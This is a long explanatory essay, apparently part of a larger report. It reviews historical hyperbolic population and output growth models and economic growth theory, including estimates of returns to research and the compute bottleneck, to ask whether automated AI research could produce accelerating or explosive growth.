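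World population growth nevertheless kept accelerating until the 1960s, because death rates in poorer countries were falling faster than birth rates. The doomsday formula therefore still fit the data well, even though the mechanism that might justify it had already failed in the richest countries. Part of the post-war acceleration came from a one-off fall in mortality, so the good fit in those decades was weaker evidence for the feedback loop than it seemed.

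Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation did not, but the paper ended by proposing a "peoplo-stat", some way of halving the birth rate and keeping families at just over two children, and mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. The world birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to MacEachern, and IISD's *Global population to peak this century* gives 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990.

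Population is still rising because the large generations born earlier are now having children. The UN (2024) expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. That path looks somewhat like a logistic curve. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms (2010) proposed replacing the hyperbola with S-shaped curves that would yield an estimate of the planet's carrying capacity. But population growth slowed mainly because richer and better-educated parents wanted smaller families, long before food or space ran out. A fitted ceiling would reflect those choices and be little guide to how many people the Earth could support.

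Kremer accounted for the slowdown with a more general version of his model, in which population takes time to respond to technology, so incomes gradually rise, and population growth falls at high incomes. The same feedback then produces thousands of years of accelerating growth followed by a slowdown. This makes the theory more realistic, but it also means that no one could have predicted the timing of the slowdown from the accelerating phase alone.

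### World output and Roodman's model

Output per person kept rising after the transition, so world output could in principle still fit a hyperbola even though population does not.

Over ten thousand years, output follows a hyperbola surprisingly well. The economist David Roodman fitted one in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, published by Open Philanthropy in 2020, and added random shocks. In his model, a war, plague or lucky invention permanently moves the economy to a higher or lower level, which changes how fast it grows. The model therefore produces a range of possible futures instead of a single curve, and in half of them output goes to infinity by 2047.

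A simplified version shows where the fit is good and where it fails. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, fitted world output with a hyperbola in which output rises as one over the square of the time left, so m is 1.5. Such a curve grows by 2/(t* − t) a year. With Roodman's blowup date of 2047, it can be compared with the dates at which Davidson reports that growth in Roodman's data first passed each level:

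| Annual growth of world output | Date on the curve | Date in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | about 4600 BC | 5000 BC |
| 0.3% | about 1380 | 1400 |
| 3% | about 1980 | shortly after 1900 |
| 30% | about 2040 | not reached |

The first two dates match the curve closely. Growth then reached 3 per cent a year well before the curve predicted, but it has stayed near that level since, whereas the curve predicted about 7 per cent by 2019.

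Roodman acknowledged that growth in recent decades had been slower than his model predicted. Random shocks explain this poorly because they are independent from one period to the next, so many decades of steady growth would require a long run of bad luck. The demographic transition is a better explanation because it persists, and a model fitted only to output doesn't account for it.

Davidson notes that output per person in the richest economies has grown at about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. These figures are much more reliable than the ancient ones, so he gives them more weight when forecasting the near future, and gives the ten-thousand-year trend more weight the further ahead he forecasts. Economists in a survey he cites expected growth closer to the recent trend. All of them thought it at least 90 per cent likely that growth in output per person would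 average below 5 per cent a year to 2100, though the survey showed them only twentieth-century data and did not ask about AI.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson drew a different curve through similar data. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, written in 2000, he described two million years of output as three periods of exponential growth, with a fast change from each to the next:

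| Mode | Doubling time of world output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

Growth within each mode is exponential. Almost all the increase in the growth rate happens during the two transitions, to farming and then to industry, and the transition to farming was sharper. Hanson's fit suggests this is because farming replaced hunting, while industry grew alongside farming and needed its products.

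Dividing the last doubling time by the same two ratios gives a next mode in which the world economy doubles every nine to sixteen days. Hanson thought such a mode might appear within a century, because each earlier mode had ended after output grew by a factor of a few hundred, but he said the data suggested this only "weakly".

Hanson's fitted industrial mode was heading toward a doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 11 per cent growth a year, which the world economy has never sustained. At 3 per cent a year, output doubles in about 23 years, and the same ratios give a next doubling time of one to two months. Growth that fast, or the even faster growth implied by the 6.3-year figure, would transform the world, but both estimates assume that a third transition would resemble the past two.

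This is the historical case for treating takeoff as a change of regime. Growth on Roodman's curve speeds up because the economy gets larger, so current growth should already be rising. Hanson's curve is easier to reconcile with the past century, since growth can stay steady for generations and then increase a hundredfold. But his curve has no threshold, and the doubling times don't explain what set off farming or industry, so they give little help in recognising the start of another transition.

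### A logistic reading of history

The physicist Theodore Modis applied a logistic curve to an even longer record. In his 2002 paper *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he combined several authors' lists of milestones in the history of the universe, life and civilisation, and measured how fast they followed one another. An exponential curve fitted these milestones, but so did a logistic curve with its midpoint near the end of the twentieth century. If the logistic curve is right, change is now about as fast as it will ever be, and later milestones will come further apart.

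Bellina and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to a list of this kind, which ranges from the origin of the Milky Way to the emergence of democracy, and obtained a blowup in 2029. A second list gave 2027. Both dates are close to the doomsday date, but this is poor confirmation because people who compile such lists around the year 2000 remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, so the gaps shrink toward the compiler's own time. Bellina and colleagues also warn against assuming that one process produces both patterns, since in their model the population follows a hyperbola, but for milestones only the rate at which they occur does. They add that the step-by-step version of their model never reaches infinity, which is consistent with Ord's theorem.

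### Garfinkel's critique and the defence

Hyperbolic and growth-mode models both rely on historical figures that were estimated long afterwards. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, made this his main objection in his 2020 essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He argued that population figures for most of history are little better than guesses, and that a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution explains the reliable data about as well as continuous acceleration does.

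Published estimates of world population range from about 150 million to 330 million for the year 1, and from 1 million to 10 million for 10,000 BC. Estimates of ancient output are even less reliable. In *Estimating World GDP*, DeLong (1998) took his population figures from Kremer and, for one of his two series, inferred income per person before 1820 from an assumed relationship with population growth. A hyperbolic trend in such a series is therefore not independent evidence that the economy grew hyperbolically. Hanson's analysis also used DeLong's figures.

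Comparing average growth rates shows how much depends on the early data. The doomsday formula appears beside the rates from Kremer's table:

| Period | Growth per year, Kremer's estimates | Growth per year, doomsday formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5000–1000 BC | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 0.12% | 0.04% |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.09% | 0.13% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.18% | 0.24% |
| 1700–1800 | 0.39% | 0.36% |
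| 1800–1900 | 0.59% | 0.57% |
| 1900–1950 | 0.87% | 0.99% |

The theory fits the data very well from 1700 to 1900 but poorly before 1500. Population grew almost three times as fast in the last millennium BC as in the following one, although it was much smaller, whereas the theory requires growth to speed up as population rises. Other published estimates for the first millennium AD, 300 million at the start and 310 million at the end, imply growth of only 0.003 per cent a year. Without the data before 1500, there are only about four centuries of rising growth, beginning near the Industrial Revolution, which is what Garfinkel's single jump would look like if it happened gradually.

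Yakovenko's analysis supports part of this. Using population data from 10,000 BC to 2023, he found that the hyperbola with a blowup near 2030 fits only from about 1700 to 2000. Before that, population followed a much slower curve, which would have put today's population at 0.8 billion if it had continued. The two curves meet in about 1693, when the speed of growth roughly quadrupled. Yakovenko attributes the change to industrialisation and fossil fuels. But his earlier curve also accelerates and blows up in the year 3130, so his result combines gradual acceleration with a jump.

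Even if the long-run population data are guesses, there is a strong argument that growth accelerated. If population had always grown at 0.2 per cent a year, close to its rate between 1500 and 1700, counting back from 610 million people in 1700 would give about one person in 8300 BC. Growth must therefore have been far slower for most of prehistory. Kremer likewise wrote that there "can be little doubt" that growth had risen over human history.

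That reply proves acceleration but not a hyperbola, since two jumps would satisfy it equally well. Defenders of the smooth version argue that a larger population has more potential inventors at every date, so some acceleration should also occur between the jumps. They add that shocks as large as the Black Death could hide a steady trend for centuries, which Roodman's model allows for. But this allowance also makes a hyperbola hard to refute, because if a thousand flat years can be explained as bad luck, the years that fit the model provide little support for it.

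Davidson makes a weaker claim that doesn't depend on trusting any of the models. He argues that growth has increased greatly over history, so 120 years of steady growth are not enough reason to rule out a further increase. Garfinkel's criticism doesn't undermine this argument, which assumes only that growth accelerated in the past. However, the argument doesn't provide a date or a growth exponent.

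The blowup dates were never well determined. Yakovenko cites work by Johansen and Sornette, who fitted population data up to 2000 with blowup dates fixed in advance at 2030, 2040 and 2050. All three fitted reasonably well, because a steeper exponent could offset a later date. Yakovenko replaces the hyperbola with a curve that rises to a finite peak and then falls. It fits the years from 1700 to 2023 closely and gives a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The UN figure for 2026 is already above that, though Yakovenko used World Bank numbers, which are slightly lower.

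### From population to AI

The historical values of m, about 2 for population and 1.5 for output, do not apply to AI research. They depend on how much the supply of land limited farming, how quickly populations responded to better harvests, and how many people had the chance to invent. A feedback loop through chips, software and AI researchers has different links, so its strength has to be measured directly.

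The population hyperbolas failed because, after the demographic transition, more output no longer led to more people. More ideas still led to more output, but losing the link from output to population was enough to stop the acceleration. Output settled into roughly exponential growth instead of collapsing or reaching a ceiling, an outcome none of the hyperbolas had allowed for. An AI feedback loop could end in the same way if, for example, better AI stopped leading to more research because some essential input could not grow with it.

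Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the slowdown in population growth as the cancellation of the singularity and suggests that AI could revive it by turning money into researchers. Davidson makes the same argument using growth theory, with AI systems replacing people in the old feedback loop. The time it takes to raise a child would have stopped the population's hyperbolic growth by about 2002. That limit would not apply to AI systems, which can be copied far faster, although AI has slow steps of its own.

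The way the doomsday forecast failed is also a reason to monitor growth rates as well as levels. An AI capability index could likewise stay on a forecast curve for some time after its growth had stopped accelerating. The length of the delay would depend on how far ahead of the curve AI had been and how precisely anyone could measure its capability.

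## Growth theory when AI does the research

AI could restore the feedback loop that the demographic transition broke, but progress might then slow down, stay steady or blow up. The outcome depends mainly on two numbers that economists already used to describe human research.

### How research effort becomes progress

Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster. The economist Charles Jones showed in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this. Davidson notes that the number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years, while growth in income per person has stayed constant. Jones's revised equation is:

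dA/dt = d L^a A^(1−b)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and d is a constant.

The exponent *a* allows for duplicated effort. If researchers never duplicated each other's work, doubling their number would double the rate of progress, and *a* would be 1. In practice some of them try the same ideas, so *a* is usually lower. If *a* is 0.6, doubling the workforce speeds up progress by about 52 per cent.

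The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, d L^a A^(−b), which falls as A rises. With b at 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate for a given workforce by 29 per cent.

With a fixed workforce, L^a is constant and the equation becomes the standard growth equation with m = 1 − b. Since m is below 1, the growth rate falls over time. If b is 0.5 and technology initially grows at 40 per cent a year, then A = (1 + 0.2t)². Each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the one before, and growth falls to 13 per cent a year after ten years and 8 per cent after twenty.

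Growth stays constant only if L^a rises as fast as A^b, so technology grows at a/b times the growth rate of the research workforce. Economists call this *semi-endogenous growth* because the research happens inside the model, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the population that supplies the researchers grows, which is set outside the model.

### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Let C be the amount of compute, and let A be algorithmic efficiency, measured by how many AI researchers of a given ability each unit of compute can run. The workforce is then L = C × A, and Jones's equation becomes:

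dA/dt = d (CA)^a A^(1−b) = d C^a A^(1+a−b)

The growth exponent m is therefore 1 + a − b. It is above 1 exactly when a is greater than b, or equivalently when the *return to research*, r = a/b, is above 1.

The return to research, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^a, and each doubling of efficiency divides it by 2^b, so the growth rate returns to its original value after r = a/b doublings of efficiency. If r is 1.2, a doubled AI workforce can raise efficiency by a factor of 2.3 before growth falls back to its old rate. The workforce has more than doubled again by then, so growth accelerates. If r is 0.86, efficiency rises by a factor of only 1.8, and each round is weaker than the last.

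This test works only if A is measured so that doubling it doubles the effective AI workforce. There is no reason to expect that doubling a benchmark score, for example, would do this.

The table compares three AI workforces with a fixed human one. All four cases start at A = 1 with growth of 40 per cent a year, and a is 0.6 throughout.

| Year | Fixed human workforce (b = 0.5) | AI, r = 0.86 (b = 0.7) | AI, r = 1 (b = 0.6) | AI, r = 1.2 (b = 0.5) |
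|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 9 | 29 | 55 | 165 |
| 20 | 25 | 357 | 2,981 | 9.8 million |
| 25 | 36 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite |

The first and last columns have the same a and b, so ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both. They differ only because progress adds to the workforce in the last column. When r is 0.86, the curve is (1 + 0.04t)^10, and each doubling takes 7 per cent longer than the one before. When r is 1.2, the curve is (1 − 0.04t)^(−10), and each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time.

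A return r below 1 leads to a slowdown only if compute is fixed. If compute grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows at r/(1 − r) times that rate. When r is 0.86, efficiency grows about six times as fast as compute. If a growing human workforce did the research instead, efficiency would grow only 0.86 times as fast as the workforce. Steady investment in chips could therefore sustain very fast exponential growth.

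The same equation can yield a slowdown, an exponential or a blowup, depending on its exponents and on who supplies the labour. It can't yield a ceiling while b stays constant, because A keeps rising, however slowly. It yields a logistic curve only if we add the assumption that ideas become ever harder to find as A approaches the ceiling, so that b rises without limit.

### Restoring the loop from output to researchers

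In the models so far, the stock of chips is fixed or grows at a rate that doesn't depend on output. In a real economy, higher output pays for more chips, and Davidson's 2021 argument relies on this link. He distinguishes inputs that grow when output grows, which economists call accumulable, from those that don't. For most of history, labour, capital and technology were all accumulable. Together they had increasing returns, meaning that doubling all three more than doubled output, so growth accelerated.

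After the demographic transition, extra output could still increase capital and technology but no longer labour, and capital and technology alone did not have increasing returns. Growth became semi-endogenous, with a rising number of researchers offsetting the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. If AI could substitute for people, extra output could again increase labour, because an economy could use it to build more AI systems.

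The same theory predicts stagnation if AI can't do this. As population growth slows, the research workforce will grow more slowly, and income growth should fall with it. Davidson therefore finds both stagnation and growth above 30 per cent a year plausible this century.

Restoring the link makes acceleration possible but doesn't guarantee it, since the loop could still be too weak. The effect also depends on which link AI restores. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude in their review of this literature that automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would be enough to raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it alone.

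### Full and partial automation

The switch from human to AI labour won't happen all at once. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) treats research as a bundle of tasks, some done by people and the rest by machines. In this model, the effect of automation depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is below 1, the tasks are complements, and plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another.

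Aghion and colleagues regard this as the natural case. If machines take over some research tasks and automation then stops, researchers can concentrate on the remaining tasks. Technology reaches a higher level than it otherwise would have, but its long-run growth rate returns to what it was.

If machines instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, a fixed number of researchers works on ever fewer tasks, and the number of people per task grows exponentially. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year has the same long-run effect as increasing the research workforce by 4 per cent a year. The result is exponential growth with no increase in population, even though research always needs some people.

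Full automation of research can produce a blowup. Capital, K, replaces research labour, and the equation becomes dA/dt = K A^(1−b). Better technology increases output, part of which becomes new capital, so K rises along with A. Aghion and colleagues proved that A then reaches infinity in finite time whenever b is below 1. This agrees with the test for r, because a is 1 here. If ordinary production is fully automated instead, while technology still improves at a steady rate, the growth rate rises exponentially but remains finite at every date.

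They also argued that partial automation could cause a blowup if the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. The economist Philip Trammell found an error in their proof and supplied a correct one. In December 2025 Charles Jones gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which found a simpler proof that he published as *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026). In the letters used here, with v for the percentage rise in output from a 1 per cent improvement in technology, the condition is:

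[v/(1 − α)] × [β/b] > 1

Machines do a share α of production tasks and a share β of research tasks. The first bracket measures how strongly better technology increases capital, and the second measures how strongly more capital improves technology. If α, β and b are all 0.5, the brackets are 2v and 1, so growth blows up if v is above 0.5. A higher β can make up for a lower α, so there is no single percentage of automation at which growth becomes explosive.

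### How weak loops can combine

AI progress depends on chips as well as software, and each can improve the other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, where progress in one sector helps research in the others and higher output pays for more research in all of them. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

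The table gives a made-up example with two sectors. Each entry is a return to research, meaning the number of doublings in the column's sector that one doubling in the row's sector can support.

| One doubling in | Doublings supported in software | Doublings supported in hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Hardware | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Software on its own has a return of 0.7 and hardware 0.6, both well below the threshold of 1, so neither could sustain acceleration alone. But if both double, software can double a further 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 times and hardware 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 times, where the 0.4 comes from hardware's effect on software and the 0.5 from software's effect on hardware. Together they are therefore above the threshold.

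In general, the combined strength is the table's largest eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the table scales a set of gains whose proportions it leaves unchanged. Here the table turns equal gains in both sectors into equal gains 1.1 times as large, so the largest eigenvalue is 1.1. Growth blows up if the largest eigenvalue is above 1. With a single sector, the table has one entry and the eigenvalue is r. Jones's proof applies the same test to technology and capital.

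Two sectors that are each too weak alone pass the test together if the product of their cross-links is greater than the product of their shortfalls from 1. In the example, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 exceeds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The cross-links can be much weaker if one sector is already close to the threshold. If software's own return were 0.95 and hardware's 0.5, the product of the cross-links would only have to exceed 0.025, so links of 0.25 and a little over 0.1 would be enough.

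That may explain why, in a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and just 5 per cent automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. The 5 per cent figure is low because the scenario already makes the large assumption that software research is fully automated. A minimum generation time would also keep growth finite.

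Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress on its own at roughly 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These estimates are judgements, and they aren't independent, so multiplying them would be misleading. Given these estimates, someone who doubts the software loop might still expect acceleration from the chip loops, though probably at the chip industry's slower pace.

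### The weak-links objection

The main objection is that an economy's weakest links limit its output. Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts Jones's further point that electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet all transformed the American economy without changing its long-run growth rate.

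Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turned this into a calculation. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. With an elasticity of substitution σ below 1, output is multiplied by:

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ))

At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, tasks combine like the steps of a job that must be done one after another. If one step takes 2 per cent of the time, doing it instantly makes the whole job only about 2 per cent faster. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP. Cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti approximate as half of all labour income, accounts for about a third.

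| Elasticity of substitution | Infinite productivity in software (2% of GDP) | In cognitive work (33%) | In 95% of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | 20 times |
| 0.75 | +6% | 3.4 times | 8,000 times |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. The third column shows most of the dispute, since raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.75 turns a modest gain into a more than threefold one. In every row with an elasticity below 1, however, the gain happens only once. If people always have to do the remaining 5 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a per cent a year.

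They also looked for weak links in the historical record. They estimate that 87 per cent of productivity growth in American business as a whole from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks. The estimate depends on using ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines were doing in each year, a step they call "heroic", and it falls to 57 per cent if the elasticity is 0.1. Under either estimate, most growth came from giving machines new tasks rather than making them better at old ones.

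Their forecasts come from a model in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. Φ measures the strength of this loop across the whole economy, as r does for AI research. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If Φ is below 1, long-run growth in income per person is Φ/(1 − Φ) times population growth, which has the same form as the result for an AI workforce on growing compute.

If machines keep improving as they have across American business, Φ is 0.95. With the population growing at 1 per cent a year, income growth would eventually reach 19 per cent, but it would rise so slowly that it would be only 2.5 per cent in 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, Φ is 2.06. Growth then passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. With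 m at 2.06 and initial growth of 4.2 per cent, the one-variable blowup formula gives about 23 years until income becomes infinite, which weak links lengthen to about 40.

In the slower scenario, Jones and Tonetti also varied whether machines can eventually do every task. In one version income blows up, and in another growth falls back to a low rate, but the paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

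### Weak links inside AI research

The objection is stronger against predictions about GDP than against predictions about AI itself, because nursing and house-building can hold back the economy without slowing software research. Jones similarly argues that an AI that is superhuman at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system long before weak links allowed large economic gains.

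But AI research may also have weak links. Benjamin Jones (2025), a co-author of the 2017 paper, shows that AI's effect on any research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. These three factors also determine whether a loop with r above 1 accelerates.

When people still do some of the research, a 1 per cent rise in A increases total research effort by only 1 per cent multiplied by AI's share of research costs. The growth exponent is then 1 − b plus a times that share, which exceeds 1 only when the share is above 1/r. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, AI has to account for more than 83 per cent of research costs.

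Suppose AI's share of the cost starts at 90 per cent, with an elasticity of 0.5 and growth of 40 per cent a year. As AI improves, its work becomes cheap and the human tasks take up more of the cost. AI's share falls to 83 per cent by the time A reaches 1.8. Growth peaks there, at barely above 40 per cent a year, and falls to 15 per cent by the time A reaches 100. If every task were automated, growth at A = 100 would be 63 per cent a year and still rising.

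This calculation assumes that people keep the same tasks. If they hand over more tasks as AI improves, the result can reverse. In the example, AI's share of costs holds steady if the fraction of tasks left to people falls by about 29 per cent each time A doubles. Total research effort then grows almost as fast as A, and the growth exponent returns to nearly 1.1, its value under full automation. Davidson and colleagues likewise found that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough.

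The strongest reply to Jones and Tonetti therefore accepts the logic of weak links and disputes the pace of automation. In their own model, the loop eventually dominates unless people have to do some essential tasks for ever. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to assume, and growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest scenario the piece attributes to Jones. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, similarly traces most of the gap between the two camps to how seriously they take bottlenecks.

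The list of tasks may not be fixed. Jones and Tonetti assume that it is, but they allow for new ways of doing old tasks, as when a tractor replaced an ox and plough. AI researchers might likewise find a method that avoids a slow step. Running experiments may be the hardest step to avoid, because a fixed stock of chips limits how many trials even a vast AI workforce can carry out. More efficient algorithms would reduce the compute needed for some trials, but trials that have to be as large as the newest models would still use up the available compute.

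Spending on computation offers some evidence about the elasticity, though it is hard to interpret. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), the economist John Quiggin writes that as computation has become cheaper over the decades, demand has grown just fast enough to keep information technology's share of the economy roughly constant. That implies an elasticity of demand close to 1, far above the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for substitution between tasks. The two figures are compatible, however, because a low elasticity combined with steady automation could also produce a constant share. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, cheaper machines reduce the share of spending that goes to machines, and automating new tasks raises it again. In that case, growth would still depend on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks.

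## Measured returns to AI research

If AI systems did all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would keep accelerating only if the return to research, r, were above 1. Economists estimate r from past research, nearly all of it done by people, and their estimates for AI fall on both sides of 1. During that past research, computing power for experiments grew along with the number of researchers, which would not happen with a fixed stock of chips.

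### Estimating r from growth rates

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, because the ratio equals r once both are growing steadily. From 1948 to 2014, American productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, which gives an r of about 0.27. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), took these figures from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who used a slightly different method and got about 0.32. At that value, doubling research effort raises productivity by only a quarter.

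Bloom and colleagues also found that, in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, it takes more and more research to keep progress steady. This shows that b, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is above zero, but it doesn't show that r is below 1.

The American data are less informative than a figure like 0.32 suggests. Research effort and productivity rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that nearly seven decades of data are worth about three independent observations for separating the benefit of extra research from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They could not rule out from their own fit that research effort had no effect (p = 0.13). The estimate of r is therefore only as reliable as the prior belief that more research of this kind produces more progress.

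### Estimates for software

Estimates for software are higher:

| Field | Growth in efficiency | r | 90% range | r from dividing growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | doubles every 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | doubles every 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 | 1.7 |
| Logic (SAT) solvers | doubles every 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 | 4.2 |
| Linear programming | doubles every 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 | 1.5 |
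| Chess (Stockfish) | 55% a year | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 | 2.4 |

The chess range follows from a standard error of 0.15. Only chess has a detailed record, with 255 measurements of the Stockfish program's efficiency and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. For each of the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average growth rate, so their estimate of r depends heavily on what they assumed about it beforehand. They measured research effort by counting the people who published in a field, and that count depends on which papers they included in the field. They inferred the growth rate for logic solvers from another paper's remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

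Chess also shows that the simple division can be badly wrong. It gives 2.4, while the full model gives 0.8, which is not significantly below 1. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, summarises the software results as about 1.25 and uses that as its default, but every range in the table except the one for logic solvers includes values below 1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites these results and a 2025 Forethought report by Eth and Davidson, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* The paper treats both as evidence that ideas get harder to find in software too, so a fixed team of people could not sustain an acceleration.

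*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for language models using two measures of research effort. Counting published papers gave a central estimate above 1, higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning. The second measure was OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. Each year, its compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled. With compute at two-thirds of research spending, those figures imply an r of about 0.95.

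Both measures miss research done elsewhere. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique inspired by work in computer vision, and OpenAI draws on academic research. Because academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the equation holds for a sudden automation of research. Economists designed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, and it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. It also treats better AI as more researchers, but better AI might instead mean smarter researchers, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth.

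### The compute bottleneck

In a software-only loop, the number of AI researchers can multiply, but *experimental compute*, the computing power they need to test ideas, stays fixed. Suppose doubling both researchers and compute doubles research effort, and compute accounts for two-thirds of the effect. Doubling the researchers alone then raises effort by only 26 per cent, so the effective return is a third of r. Ho and Whitfill found that this adjustment puts all their estimates for AI below 1. The estimate from OpenAI's inputs falls from 0.95 to about 0.32.

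That calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute of 1. If the elasticity is higher, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, perhaps by choosing which ones to run more carefully, and an r above 1 is enough for an explosion. If it is lower, the fixed stock of chips caps research effort however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances, in which case a fixed team of people could have produced one too.

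In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity from data on research compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. A company that can easily replace staff with chips should respond by buying many more chips per employee. In the 27 company-years of data, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to compute prices went with a 2.6 per cent rise in research compute per employee, which makes compute and staff good substitutes.

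They then repeated the analysis with a different input, the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet wages shrank as a share of spending. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Economic theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

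| Data used | Elasticity with research compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All, with compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 and 2.58 are on opposite sides of the threshold. The version with research compute has better data. However, if that version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the elasticity, which fell from 2.58 to −0.10. This drop is evidence against the version with research compute, but it does not settle the question.

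Both versions also assume that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, a ratio that comes from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same year, in which experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute and final training runs took 10 per cent. A constant error in the ratio would not change the elasticity, but a ratio that shifted over time would distort it. Such a shift would affect the version with near-frontier experiments more, because the assumption in effect holds the number of experiments constant.

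Human work could also be the scarce input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the maximum research capacity when some tasks still need people and compute is unlimited. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, capacity can reach at most 4 times that of the human researchers alone when AI can do half the tasks, and 100 times when it can do 90 per cent. Such a limit would rule out a blowup but still allow a very large speed-up.

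Ho and Whitfill propose settling the matter with experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute: asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

A shortage of compute would matter less if small experiments could stand in for large ones. That depends on whether improvements found in small models are the ones that matter in large models.

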